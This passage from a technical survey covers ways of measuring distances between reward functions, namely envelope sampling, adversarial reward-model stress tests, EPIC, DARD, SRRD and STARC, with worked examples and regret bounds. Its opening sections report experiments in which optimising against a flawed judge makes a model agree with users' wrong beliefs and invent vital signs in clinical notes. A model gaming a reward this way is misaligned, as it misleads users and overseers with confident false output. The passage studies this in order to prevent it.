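"Envelope sampling" is a proposed way to keep F small. For each response, it takes the highest probability under any model trained on a reward near the current judge. It then scales these probabilities to sum to 1 and draws responses from the resulting distribution. No other distribution has a smaller worst-case F. The argument assumes that the true reward is also near the judge, which typically can't be verified.

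In one experiment, a language model answered trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong belief, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model was initially wrong 3.1% of the time, but optimising against the judge raised this to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the model's ordinary answers left the error rate above 33%, because 97% of those answers were right and revealed nothing about the judge's mistake. Correcting it with 256 envelope samples, half of them wrong answers, reduced the error rate to 2.1%.

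A second experiment used only eight labelled examples. The model wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations, and the judge, which scored completeness, overrated notes with invented vital signs. Training raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8% when the labelled notes came from the original model, but lowered it to 1.0% when they came from the envelope. The reference labels came from another language model, so this result depends on that model's judgement, whereas in the trivia task the right answers were known.

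Envelope sampling suggests adding rollouts from a policy trained on the learned reward to EPIC's coverage distribution. These rollouts would have revealed the mirage, but they require the policy training that EPIC is meant to avoid, and they may not be enough. Dandapanthula and colleagues found that labelling the optimised model's own outputs is insufficient when the judge overrates several kinds of bad response by different amounts. The model concentrates on the most overrated kind, so labelling misses the others until someone corrects the judge's rating of that kind.

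Adversarial search looks for errors directly. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) uses a reward model to guide the generation of responses that the same model misjudges. The search considered only the top five candidates. Allowing ten or more uncovered more errors on responses that people would reject, but made the text less readable, so the paper kept the limit at five and acknowledges that its coverage is incomplete.

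*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) attacks models that score each step of a chain of reasoning. Its search keeps a varied archive of attacks, sorted into cells, instead of only the most successful one. The paper records the cells the search has visited separately from those where it has confirmed an error, meaning a change that makes correct reasoning wrong but raises its score. A visited cell with no confirmed error may still be unsafe, because showing that it is safe would require a proven upper bound on the error throughout the cell, which a finite search can only approximate.

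### Assuming smoothness

Without some bound, a disagreement could lie between the samples no matter how many are taken. The Lipschitz condition provides a bound by giving every disagreement a minimum width, as it does in the regret bound for continuous spaces. With L = 10, a disagreement of 1 at some point extends almost 0.05 in every direction. A grid of samples will detect it if every point is less than 0.05 from the nearest sample.

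In a unit square, a 15-by-15 grid of 225 samples is fine enough. In ten dimensions, a grid needs 32 samples along each axis, or about 10¹⁵ in all, so the guarantee is impractical for most simulated robots even if the smoothness assumption is true. Samples cannot confirm that assumption either, because the reward may be steepest where nobody has sampled. False reward can also be harmful when it satisfies the assumption, since a wide, gentle hill gives the agent a slope to climb and may be easier for training to find than a narrow spike.

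## Comparing rewards only on transitions that can occur

EPIC's canonical form subtracts the average reward for moving from a state to a random next state, but in most environments the agent cannot make most of those moves. Suppose an agent in a corridor of 100 cells moves one cell left or right at each step. If EPIC draws an action and a next cell uniformly at random, the agent could make only one in 100 of the drawn moves. A learned reward is trained on nothing like the other 99, so it may assign them arbitrary values, and those values make up 99% of the average.

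Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues described this flaw in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, using the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. They also constructed a reward that equals a shaped version of the true one on every possible transition and returns random noise on all others. No agent could encounter the noise, but EPIC still measured a large distance between this reward and the true one. That distance is useful if the dynamics may change, since the noisy transitions could then occur, but misleading if the dynamics stay the same.

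### DARD's transformation

The Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) draws next states from a transition model T, which gives the probability of each next state after a given state and action. For a transition (s,a,s'), let A be a random action, let S' be a next state that T produces from s, and let S'' be one that it produces from s'. The transformed reward is

C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γ · E[R(s',A,S'')] − E[R(s,A,S')] − γ · E[R(S',A,S'')]

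The DARD distance is the Pearson distance between two transformed rewards over the coverage distribution, as in EPIC. The table compares the averages in the two formulas. The last two columns give the share of queries that are possible moves when the agent steps from cell 5 to cell 6 of the corridor.

| Average | EPIC | DARD | Possible, EPIC | Possible, DARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added, times γ | from s' to a random state | from s' to a state that can follow it | 1% | 100% |
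| Subtracted | from s to a random state | from s to a state that can follow it | 1% | 100% |
| Subtracted, times γ | from a random state to a random state | from a successor of s to a successor of s' | 1% | 50% |

In DARD's last average, the starting cell S' is 4 or 6, and the next cell S'' is 5 after moving left or 7 after moving right. Both moves are possible from cell 6. The formula also includes the rewards for moving left from cell 4 to cell 5 and right from cell 4 to cell 7, which are impossible but much closer to real moves than a jump across the corridor.

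These mismatched pairs are necessary for removing shaping. If we shape R with a potential Φ, the four terms of the formula change by

- γΦ(s') − Φ(s)
- γ²Φ(S'') − γΦ(s')
- −γΦ(S') + Φ(s)
- −γ²Φ(S'') + γΦ(S')

After averaging, these changes add up to zero, so shaping does not change the transformed reward. If the last term instead used a true successor of S', its potential would not cancel the γ²Φ(S'') in the second line.

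The last term also makes DARD slow to compute. In EPIC it is the same for every transition and can be dropped, but in DARD it varies with s and s'. Wulfe and colleagues used a grid of 64 actions for one environment, because a policy may try almost any action while it trains. Each transition then needs 64² = 4,096 queries for the last term alone, or about 410 million for their 100,000 transitions.

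### What the transition model must get right

DARD needs a transition model, which can be a simulator, a simple physical rule or a model learned from data. In one task, Wulfe and colleagues assumed that every moving object keeps its velocity. The model predicts only one step at a time, so its errors do not build up as they would over a long simulated trajectory.

The dynamics must also stay much the same after deployment. Suppose two rewards for a cleaning robot differ only for actions inside a locked room. The DARD distance between them may be almost zero, which will be misleading once someone unlocks the door.

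The proof that shaping cancels uses no property of the transition model T, so even a very inaccurate model gives a distance of zero between two rewards that differ only by shaping and scaling. The model's errors matter only when the rewards differ in other ways. A model that predicts impossible next states can make two rewards look different when they disagree only on transitions that never happen, and one that misses some possible next states can make different rewards look alike. For example, a driving model trained on data with few collisions may never predict one, and DARD may then miss a disagreement about collisions. DARD will still detect the disagreement through the first term, R(s,a,s'), if the coverage distribution itself contains collisions.

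Something similar happened with a learned model of a robot arm. The model predicted movements that were too large when the arm was near its target, so it skipped some states where the rewards disagreed, and the computed distances between the rewards were too low.

Wulfe and colleagues suggest using DARD when an engineer retrains the reward of a system already in use. The engineer would compare the new reward with the old one on the old validation data and, if the distance is large, inspect the disagreements before deploying the new reward. The assumption about dynamics is plausible because the system will keep working in the same environment. But the old validation data may not cover the situations that made retraining necessary.

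### Smooth rewards and short time steps

Gleave and colleagues' regret bound for continuous spaces requires smooth rewards. DARD works poorly with such rewards because it compares each transition with its neighbours. If all the neighbours have nearly the same reward, subtracting their averages leaves little besides the errors in the learned reward.

Suppose an agent moves along a line from 0 to 1 and its reward is its position after each step. Each action moves it by a random amount with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.01. Away from the ends of the line, DARD's transformation reduces this reward to s' − s, the signed length of the step. Suppose a learned reward adds an independent error to each transition, also with a standard deviation of 0.01, and that averaging over many actions removes the errors from the other terms in the transformation. The two transformed rewards then have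 a correlation of only 0.71, and the DARD distance between them is 0.38. The EPIC distance is 0.017, because EPIC compares positions along the whole line, which vary far more than the errors do.

Making each step five times as long reduces the DARD distance to 0.10. Errors that change slowly along the line would also increase the distance less, because DARD subtracts them together with the reward.

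Wulfe and colleagues found this effect in PointMaze, the task in which an agent goes around a wall. Under random rollouts, a reward learned by regression had a DARD distance of 0.195 from the true reward and an EPIC distance of 0.015. With time steps five times as long, the distances were 0.016 and 0.006. Noise may not explain all of the 0.195 DARD distance, since policies trained on the learned reward did clearly worse in the original task, with a mean return of −8.0 compared with −4.7 for the true reward.

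PointMaze was also an easy case for EPIC. Its true reward does not depend on the next state, so learned rewards tend not to depend on it either, and impossible next states barely distort the EPIC distance.

Wulfe and colleagues conclude that DARD is suitable only where at least some neighbouring transitions have clearly different rewards. For this reason, they had to lengthen the time between states in their own robot-arm task and add a bonus for reaching the target.

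### The objections of the STARC paper

Skalse and colleagues object that DARD's transformed reward is not a shaped version of the original. Shaping adds a function of s' and a function of s, whereas DARD's last term depends on the two states jointly. Applying the transformation a second time may therefore change the result again. They also consider it unclear whether two rewards with the same transformed reward always differ only by shaping, and whether a reward and its transformed version always rank policies the same way.

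The ranking of policies can change in the corridor. Suppose a reward is −1 for moving right from cell 4 and arriving in cell 7, which is impossible, and 0 for everything else. Every policy then earns 0, so none is better than another. But the impossible jump has a weight of 1/4 in the last average for the step from cell 5 to cell 6, so the transformed reward for that step is γ/4. The transformed reward for every other possible step is 0. An agent that maximized the transformed reward would therefore step back and forth between cells 5 and 6 forever.

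This does not prove that a small DARD distance can accompany a large regret, but nobody has ruled that out. Wulfe and colleagues give no regret bound, and the proof of EPIC's bound does not apply to DARD because it relies on canonicalisation being a form of shaping.

The DARD distance can be large even when optimizing one reward instead of the other causes no regret. In a counterexample by Skalse and colleagues, an agent cycles through three states, from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1, whatever it does. Two rewards are both 0 for these moves. For every impossible move, the first reward is 1 if the agent takes action a and 0 if it takes action b, and the second reward swaps these values. All policies earn 0 under both rewards, but with γ = 0.9 and uniform distributions, the DARD distance is 0.998, almost the same as between opposite rewards.

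This counterexample depends on the coverage distribution. Skalse and colleagues draw the state, action and next state independently, so two thirds of the comparison concerns impossible moves. If the transitions came from rollouts, as they do for Wulfe and colleagues, both transformed rewards would be 0 everywhere and the distance would be undefined. The corridor example works even with transitions from rollouts. If two rewards differ only on the jump from cell 4 to cell 7, their transformed rewards differ on the step from 5 to 6, which ordinary rollouts include.

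Skalse and colleagues also point out that although DARD uses the dynamics, it removes only shaping, not next-state redistribution. DARD therefore does not treat the two rewards on the slippery grid as equivalent.

### Rewards known only on recorded transitions

EPIC and DARD assume that we can query both rewards on any transition their formulas use. This is easy when the reward is a neural network but may be impossible for the true reward. Yu and colleagues recommend reward distances for offline evaluation on datasets that contain true rewards, but such a dataset gives the reward only for the transitions it records. Hospital records, for example, contain no reward for a change in a patient's condition that never happened.

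Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, developed the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) for such data, which may be sparse because there are few trajectories or because the environment restricts movement. For example, a ten-by-ten grid has 10,000 pairs of starting and next cells, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can produce fewer than 400 of them, however long it runs.

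Missing transitions prevent EPIC from fully removing shaping. Suppose EPIC's formula averages over eight next states but the data contain only two. Nyanhongo and colleagues add up the available rewards and still divide by eight. The estimate of m(s) then contains only a quarter of −Φ(s), so the other three quarters stay in the canonical reward.

One experiment illustrated this with a reward of 1 for every transition among eight states, shaped separately with each of 1,000 random potentials. A transition's canonical value should be the same for every potential. It was with complete data, but its standard deviation was 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with about 77% missing.

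Dividing by the number of transitions present would remove Φ(s) completely. But each state would then have its own set of next states, and the average potentials of those sets would remain. SRRD adds terms to cancel these averages.

### The canonical form of SRRD

SRRD starts with three averages like those of EPIC and DARD. It takes successors of s' and s from the data, as DARD does, but its third average covers the whole dataset, as in EPIC. These averages leave behind the potentials of four sets of states, S₁ to S₄. Four more averages cancel those potentials:

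C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S₁) − R(s,A,S₂) − γR(S₃,A,S₄) + γ²R(S₁,A,S₅) − γR(S₂,A,S₆) + γR(S₃,A,S₆) − γ²R(S₄,A,S₅)]

The table defines the sets and lists them for a ten-state example by Nyanhongo and colleagues, with states x₀ to x₉. The transition is from x₀ to x₁, and episodes end at x₆ and x₈.

| Set | Contents | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| S₁ | states that follow s' in the data | x₂, x₅, x₆, x₉ |
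| S₂ | states that follow s, except terminal ones | x₁, x₃, x₄, x₅, x₇ |
| S₃ | all states where a recorded transition starts | all except x₆ and x₈ |
| S₄ | all states where a recorded transition ends | all except x₀ |
| S₅ | states that follow those in S₁ | x₂, x₄, x₆, x₇, x₈ |
| S₆ | states that follow those in S₂ | all except x₀ and x₇ |

The potentials for S₁, for example, cancel because shaping adds γ²Φ(S₁) through the first average, where S₁ is the next state, and −γ²Φ(S₁) through the fourth, where it is the starting state. The new terms bring in potentials for S₅ and S₆, but these also cancel because each set is the next state in two averages with opposite signs.

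Most of the averages use transitions from states to their own successors, which the data are likely to contain. The last two instead pair S₃ with successors of S₂, and S₄ with successors of S₁. But S₂ is part of S₃ and S₁ is part of S₄, so the recorded transitions from S₂ to S₆ and from S₁ to S₅ are always available for these averages. S₂ leaves out terminal states to ensure this, since no transition starts from them.

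One could keep adding terms in the same way. Each round multiplies the leftover potentials by another factor of γ, so they shrink towards zero for any choice of sets. Nyanhongo and colleagues stop after one round because every further set requires more computation.

If every state can follow every other state under every action, and the data contain all these transitions, all six sets are the same and the added terms cancel. EPIC, DARD and SRRD then have the same canonical form.

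### What the theory of SRRD establishes

Nyanhongo and colleagues' main theoretical result bounds the shaping that remains when transitions are missing. They compare two rewards that differ only by shaping and are known on the same transitions. The "relative shaping error" is the part of the remaining shaping that varies between transitions, divided by nZ, where n is the number of terms left in the canonical form and Z is the largest absolute reward. If M is the largest absolute potential, this error is at most M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD.

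This is weak evidence for SRRD, because the ranking comes entirely from n, the number of terms that survive the missing data. That number is two for EPIC, three for DARD and six for SRRD, while the worst-case bound on the leftover shaping is 2M for all three. Extra terms increase nZ, the largest value the canonical reward could have, even if they do nothing to reduce the leftover shaping. Adding a reward to the formula and subtracting it again would improve the bound in the same way. Nyanhongo and colleagues acknowledge that the methods may rank differently in practice, though SRRD did best in most of their experiments.

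The theorem also assumes that almost no transitions are missing when an average pairs states with their own successors. This is often false for the estimator that Nyanhongo and colleagues mainly use, which pairs every state in one set with every state in the other. In an open grid, S₁ contains the four neighbours of s', and S₅ contains the nine cells that can follow them. Each neighbour is next to only four of those nine cells, so even ignoring actions, 20 of the 36 pairs are impossible and their rewards can't be obtained by collecting more data.

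SRRD may therefore fail to remove shaping even when the data contain every possible move. Under these conditions, Nyanhongo and colleagues report a distance of about 0.58 between two shaped versions of the same reward in one 15-by-15 grid, when it should have been 0. They also describe an estimator that averages only over recorded transitions and was generally more accurate on sparse data.

Another option is to predict the missing rewards by regression. This brings back a smoothness assumption, because the predictions are useful only if rewards vary in a simple way with the features of states and actions. Regression improved all three distances when the rewards were polynomials of those features, but tended to make them worse when the rewards were random or sinusoidal. Nyanhongo and colleagues make a similar assumption in continuous environments, where they first group states and actions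 into clusters. This clustering is safe only if the transitions it merges have similar rewards.

SRRD does have a regret bound, which DARD lacks:

J(π_A) − J(π_B) ≤ 32K‖R_A‖₂ · D_SRRD(R_A, R_B) / (1 − γ)

This is twice the EPIC bound, because the canonical form has eight terms instead of four. The proof assumes that S₃ and S₄ have the same distribution, which makes canonicalisation a form of shaping. This assumption nearly holds in long trajectories, since almost every state that ends one step also starts the next. It can fail in short episodes, as in the ten-state example, where x₀ is only a starting state and x₆ and x₈ are only final states.

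Another gap in the proof is that Nyanhongo and colleagues treat all the sets of next states as identical to show that the canonical reward averages zero. Under that condition, SRRD is the same as EPIC. If trajectories never end, the repair that works for EPIC also works here, with the largest absolute reward in place of ‖R_A‖₂.

Even a repaired bound is of little use with sparse data. A dataset with few transitions may well omit some that the optimal policies make, in which case no K is large enough. The bound also applies to the exact canonical form, which requires rewards that sparse data lack.

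### What each distance requires

All three distances require a discount factor and a coverage distribution. Their other requirements differ:

| | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward values | for any combination of state, action and next state | for transitions that are possible or nearly so | for recorded transitions |
| Knowledge of dynamics | none | a model that predicts next states | the successors of each state in the data |
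| Dynamics at deployment | may change | must stay similar | must stay similar |
| Reward queries, for N transitions and M samples each | about N × M | about N × M² | about N × M² |
| Regret bound | yes | none known | yes, under further assumptions |

With 100 transitions and 100 samples, N × M is 10,000 and N × M² is 1,000,000. In practice, DARD uses only the samples that can follow s or s', so its M can be much smaller than EPIC's. SRRD saves less because two of the averages it recalculates for every transition include all the starting states or all the ending states in the data.

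If both rewards are programs or networks, an engineer can compute any of the three distances, and the choice depends on which reward values are trustworthy. EPIC suits hand-written rewards, which are as reliable on impossible transitions as on possible ones. For a learned reward in an environment with stable dynamics, DARD avoids most of the unreliable values, if neighbouring transitions have clearly different rewards. SRRD is useful mainly when at least one of the rewards exists only as labels in a dataset.

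## STARC distances and two-sided bounds on regret

In the workshop paper *A General Framework for Reward Function Distances*, Jenner, Skalse and Gleave (2022) called EPIC and DARD ad hoc. Both distances disregard only some of the changes to a reward function that don't affect behaviour, and both have "serious pathologies in some settings". The paper proposed a general class of distances that includes EPIC as a special case. All three also worked on the STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) paper, which defines a family of distances and proves that each one gives both an upper and a lower bound on regret.

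### The three steps

A STARC distance compares two rewards in a given environment, with a given discount:

1. Canonicalise each reward with a linear function c that removes both shaping and next-state redistribution. The result c(R) may differ from R only by these two changes, and c(R₁) = c(R₂) exactly when R₁ and R₂ differ only by them.
2. Divide c(R) by its size, measured by some norm n, such as the L2 norm. If c(R) is zero everywhere, leave it as it is.
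3. Measure how far apart the two results are, using a norm or any metric that stays within constant factors of one.

EPIC has the same three steps, but its canonical form removes only shaping.

Each step leaves a choice open, so there are many STARC distances. In their theoretical work, Skalse and Abate use the L2 norm for the second step and half the L2 distance for the third. If θ is the angle between the two canonical rewards, this distance equals sin(θ/2), so it has the same scale as the EPIC distance. Unlike EPIC, it is also defined for a reward that consists only of shaping. The canonical form of such a reward is zero, so its distance from every reward that distinguishes between policies is 0.5.

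### Two canonical forms

The more practical canonical form starts from a fixed policy, for example one that picks actions at random. Let V(s) be the expected return of this policy from state s under the reward R. Then

c(R)(s,a,s') = E[R(s,a,S') − V(s) + γV(S')]

where the environment's dynamics determine S', the random next state after action a in state s. Skalse and colleagues call this form Value-Adjusted Levelling, or VAL. The right-hand side does not contain s', so all transitions with the same state and action get the same value. That value is the advantage of the action over the fixed policy, meaning how much the expected return rises if the agent takes a once and then follows the policy.

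Redistribution does not affect this value, because it preserves the mean reward for every state and action, and V depends only on those means. Shaping with a potential Φ adds γΦ(S') − Φ(s) to the reward and lowers V by Φ in every state. This changes −V(s) + γV(S') by Φ(s) − γΦ(S'), which cancels the change in the reward. The form removes only the effects of redistribution and shaping, because averaging the reward over next states is a redistribution, and adding the terms in V is shaping with V as the potential.

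EPIC's canonical form is closely related to VAL. Let V be the value function of a policy that draws its actions from D_A in a hypothetical environment where every next state is drawn from D_S, whatever the agent does. Then V(s) = m(s) + γm̄/(1 − γ), and R(s,a,s') − V(s) + γV(s') is exactly EPIC's formula. VAL uses the real environment instead and averages over the next state.

Skalse and colleagues note that V could be computed in another environment where doing so is easier. This still removes shaping. To remove redistribution as well, one would have to average the reward over the real next states before computing V. Otherwise, rewards for impossible transitions could affect V.

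The other canonical form is the minimal one, the reward with the smallest norm among all those that shaping and redistribution can produce from R. For the L2 norm, this reward is unique and is an orthogonal projection of R, found by subtracting the part of R that lies in the subspace of harmless additions. For the L∞ norm, which is the largest absolute entry, several rewards can tie for smallest. The minimal form is convenient in proofs, but Skalse and colleagues left it out of their experiments because it requires too much computation.

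### An impossible transition

With actions added, the two-state environment shows the difference from EPIC. "Stay" keeps the agent in its state, "move" takes it to the other state, and both always succeed. As before, R is 1 for arriving in state 2 and 0 for arriving in state 1, and γ = 0.9. Four of the eight combinations of state, action and next state are possible.

If we now add 10 to R on one of the impossible combinations, where the agent stays in state 1 but arrives in state 2, no agent can ever collect the 10. But the average that EPIC computes over combinations that start in state 1 rises from 0.5 to 3, which changes the canonical value of all eight combinations. Under uniform distributions, the correlation between the two canonical rewards is 0.22, and the EPIC distance is 0.63.

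We can compute VAL using the policy that chooses between staying and moving at random. This policy earns 1 on half of its steps, so V is 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 in both states. The canonical value of staying in state 1 is 0 − 5 + 0.9 × 5 = −0.5, and the canonical value of moving out of state 1 is 1 − 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 0.5. The calculation doesn't use the extra 10, so both rewards have the same canonical form and their STARC distance is 0.

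The numbers in the canonical form depend on the rule that produces it:

| Canonical form of R | Stay in 1 | Move out of 1 | Stay in 2 | Move out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAL, random policy | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| VAL, policy that always stays | 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Minimal for L2 | −0.52 | 0.03 | 0.52 | −0.03 |

All three rows rank policies in the same way as R, but they lead to different distances between R and other rewards.

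### Sound and complete distances

Skalse and colleagues ask two things of a reward distance d. The first is that a small distance should rule out a large loss. They call d sound if there is a constant U such that, for all rewards R₁ and R₂ and all policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁,R₂)

Here J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under R₁ and R₂, and the maximum and minimum run over all policies. Suppose someone replaces π₁ with π₂, neither of which has to be optimal, because π₂ has at least as high an expected return under R₂. The inequality bounds the resulting loss in true return as a share of the range between the best and the worst policy.

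Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A "distance" of 1 between any two rewards that order policies differently is sound with U = 1, because no loss can exceed the whole range, but it is useless for telling a slightly wrong reward from a terrible one. So Skalse and colleagues also want a large distance to imply that a large loss is possible. They call d complete if there is a constant L > 0 such that for all R₁ and R₂ some pair of policies satisfies J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) and

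J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁,R₂)

In addition, two rewards that are both indifferent between all policies must be at distance 0.

Every STARC distance is sound (Theorem 1 of the STARC paper) and complete (Theorem 2). EPIC is neither sound nor complete, for the reasons given earlier, and DARD is not complete.

Any two sound and complete distances d₁ and d₂ are bilipschitz equivalent, meaning that each is at most a constant multiple of the other. Let W be the worst-case loss for a pair of rewards, as a share of the range. Then L₁d₁ ≤ W because d₁ is complete, and W ≤ U₂d₂ because d₂ is sound, so d₁ ≤ (U₂/L₁)d₂. Swapping d₁ and d₂ in this argument gives the other bound.

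### Policies as points, rewards as directions

The theorems are easiest to understand geometrically. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its expected discounted visit counts, now with one count per transition. The return is again linear in these counts. The points for all policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and finitely many corners, and each corner comes from a deterministic policy.

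If the agent in the two-state environment starts in either state with equal probability, the corners are:

| Policy | Stays in 1 | Moves 1→2 | Stays in 2 | Moves 2→1 | Return under R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to 2 and stay there | 0 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 0 | 10 |
| Always stay | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Always move | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Go to 1 and stay there | 9.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The four points form a kite in a plane, and every other policy is a point inside the kite or on its edge. A reward is a direction in this plane, and its return rises steadily in that direction. The minimal form places each reward in the plane, because harmless additions are exactly the vectors at right angles to it. Adding such a vector changes the return of every point by the same amount.

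Suppose the angle θ between the reward vectors R₁ and R₂ is at most 90°. A move from one point of the polytope to another that does not lower the return under R₂ can lower the return under R₁ by at most ‖R₁‖ sin θ times the length of the move. If D is the greatest distance between two points of the polytope, the loss is therefore at most ‖R₁‖ D sin θ.

For the lower bound, Skalse and colleagues place a ball of some diameter ε inside the polytope. The plane through its centre parallel to both rewards cuts the ball in a circle, and two opposite points on that circle have equal returns under R₂. Their returns under R₁ differ by ε sin θ, in the same units.

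In these units the range of returns under R₁ is at least ε and at most D. Dividing by it gives

(ε/D) · sin θ ≤ W ≤ (D/ε) · sin θ

The kite is 13.5 across at its widest, and the largest circle that fits inside it has a diameter of 7.3, so D/ε is 1.84. With the minimal form and half the L2 distance as d, W lies between about 0.77d and 3.7d for distances up to 0.71. The upper bound is informative for any distance below 0.27. This guarantee is far more useful than the one EPIC's theorem gives, but the environment is tiny and its polytope is compact.

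### Whether the question is settled

Skalse and colleagues conclude that they have provided "essentially a complete answer" to how to measure the distance between rewards. This is true for anyone who accepts their definition of regret, works in one known finite environment and doesn't mind constant factors, though each of these conditions excludes many cases.

The constant factors in the regret bounds can hide most of what a user wants to know. The table compares each of two rewards from the two-state environment, R and the reward for changing state, with a learned reward that gives 1 only for moving from state 1 to state 2. It lists three STARC distances, all computed with L2 and then halved, and the worst-case loss as a share of the range.

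| True reward | Learned reward | VAL, random policy | VAL, always stay | Minimal | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arriving in 2 | Moving 1→2 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Changing state | Moving 1→2 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.095 |
| Arriving in 2 | Changing state | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |

An agent rewarded for moving from state 1 to state 2 has to keep moving back to do it again, so its reward is almost the same as the reward for changing state. Two of the distances reflect this. The third differs only in that it computes V from a policy that never moves. It puts the learned reward equally far from both true rewards, although the possible loss is ten times as large in one case as in the other. That policy is an obviously poor choice here, but the distance is still sound and complete, and the theorems give no basis for preferring a better policy.

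The theorems also prove only that U and L exist. Both depend on the environment, and U can be very large. Suppose an agent can take action a or b at every step and, whichever it takes, lands in a rare state with probability 0.001 and in a common state otherwise. The true reward is 1 for a and −1 for b in the rare state, and 0 in the common state. The learned reward is the same except that in the common state it gives 0.002 for a and −0.002 for b. With VAL, the random policy and halved L2, the distance between the two rewards is 0.001.

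One policy takes b in the common state and a in the rare one, and a second policy does the reverse. The second has the higher return under the learned reward, because the common state occurs 999 times as often. But the first has the highest true return of any policy, and the second has the lowest. The worst-case loss is the entire range of true returns at a distance of 0.001, so U is at least 1,000. Geometrically, the polytope is long in one direction and very thin in the other. If the rare state were ten times rarer, U would have to be about ten times larger.

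One STARC distance has an explicit constant. Skalse and colleagues prove that the range of returns, max J − min J, is a norm on canonical rewards. If the second step divides by this range and the third takes the largest absolute difference on any transition, working through the proof of Theorem 1 gives U = 2/(1 − γ), regardless of the number of states. With γ = 0.95, U is 40, and any distance below 0.025 is informative. In the rare-state example this distance is about 17 (it can exceed 1), so it detects the problem that the L2 version misses. The drawback is that computing the range requires finding the best and worst policies for each reward, and direct comparison was supposed to avoid policy training.

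In a small environment with known dynamics, one could compute W directly instead of using the distance. Both policies are points in the polytope, and the return under each reward is linear, so finding the worst pair is a linear programme, which computers can solve quickly. The constants in the theorems refer to W. A STARC distance is most useful where this calculation is infeasible, but its constants are usually unknown there too.

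### A strict notion of regret

W also counts losses that an ordinary training run would not produce. In the rare-state example, an optimal policy for the learned reward takes action a in every state and loses nothing. In the two-state environment, suppose the true reward is for arriving in state 2 and the learned reward is for changing state. An agent that maximises the learned reward moves back and forth and gets a true return of 5 out of a possible 10, so it loses 5. The worst-case loss is 10, because the learned reward gives the same return of 0.5 to the best policy under the true reward, which goes to state 2 and stays there, and to the worst, which goes to state 1 and stays there.

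Whether this strictness is a fault depends on how much one trusts the training. Training often stops early, so there is still reason to look beyond optimal policies, but an optimiser that improves a policy step by step will not switch between two policies that score equally under the reward. Skalse and Abate call their definition of regret "quite strong" and expect that a weaker guarantee would permit more lenient distances. They also note that the theory covers only single-agent settings with no hidden state.

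### Dependence on dynamics and discount

A STARC distance of 0 in one environment may not hold in another. For the reward with the extra 10, the distance changes if "stay" in state 1 begins to fail one time in five, sending the agent to state 2. The formerly impossible transition now happens, and choosing "stay" in state 1 has an expected reward of 2.2, compared with 1 in state 2. An agent that maximises this reward will keep choosing "stay" in state 1 and return there whenever it ends up in state 2. With VAL and the random policy, the STARC distance from R rises from 0 to 0.89, while the EPIC distance stays at 0.63.

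Skalse and colleagues do not consider the dependence on dynamics a meaningful limitation, because VAL needs only samples from the environment, and if the reward will be used in a new environment, one can compute the distance with that environment's dynamics. This answers the objection for an engineer who knows where the system will run, but not for one who wants a single judgement of a learned reward before that is known, which was the purpose of EPIC.

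The discount matters just as much. Shaping R with Φ(1) = 0, Φ(2) = 200 and γ = 0.9 gives a reward that is equivalent to R at that discount, so the distance between them is 0. At a discount of 0.91, the same addition equals proper shaping plus −0.01 × 200 = −2 for every arrival in state 2. R gives 1 for arriving there, so the total apart from proper shaping is −1. The shaped reward is therefore equivalent to −R, and its distance from R is 1.

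Skalse and Abate prove that this holds generally. If demonstrations leave a reward uncertain up to shaping and redistribution, as those of a Boltzmann-rational expert do, then rewards that fit the data equally well can be at distance 1 whenever the dynamics or the discount differ even slightly from those behind the data. For the discount, the theorem requires that actions affect the next state in at least one state. Restricting the candidate rewards can help. For example, if each candidate rewards only one transition, no two candidates differ by shaping. But the restriction is safe only if the true reward satisfies it.

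### Estimating the distance in continuous spaces

Theorems 1 and 2 assume finitely many states and actions. Their proofs repeatedly replace one norm with another, which changes the bounds by at most a constant factor when a reward has finitely many entries. In continuous spaces, that factor is unbounded. The explicit bound with U = 2/(1 − γ) avoids this problem because it uses the largest difference on any transition. But estimating that difference from samples requires a smoothness assumption, something like the Lipschitz condition, even though proving the bound does not.

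The distance itself is still possible to estimate. The procedure of Skalse and colleagues is:

1. Fix a policy, such as the random one, and train a neural network to predict its value V under each reward. The policy never changes, so this is a prediction task and not a search for good behaviour.
2. Draw random states and actions, and let the simulator supply the next states.
3. For each sample, compute R(s,a,s') − V(s) + γV(s'), averaging over several next states if the dynamics are random.
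4. Divide each list of results by its root mean square, and take the root mean square of the difference between the lists.

Taking the Pearson distance between the lists, as EPIC does, also gives a STARC distance. Because the simulator supplies the next states, the sample contains no impossible transitions and has a smaller space to cover. In Reacher, the simulated robot arm, that space has 13 dimensions instead of 24.

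Skalse and colleagues tried this in Reacher, where the original reward penalises large actions and distance from a target. They did not halve the STARC distance, so it runs from 0 to 2, and unrelated rewards are about 1.41 apart.

| Reward compared with the original | Distance it should have | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Original with random shaping | 0 | 0.90 |
| Original with a second, less important target | small | 1.26 |
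| Random linear function of the transition | about 1.41 | 1.38 |
| Original with the sign reversed | 2 | 1.71 |

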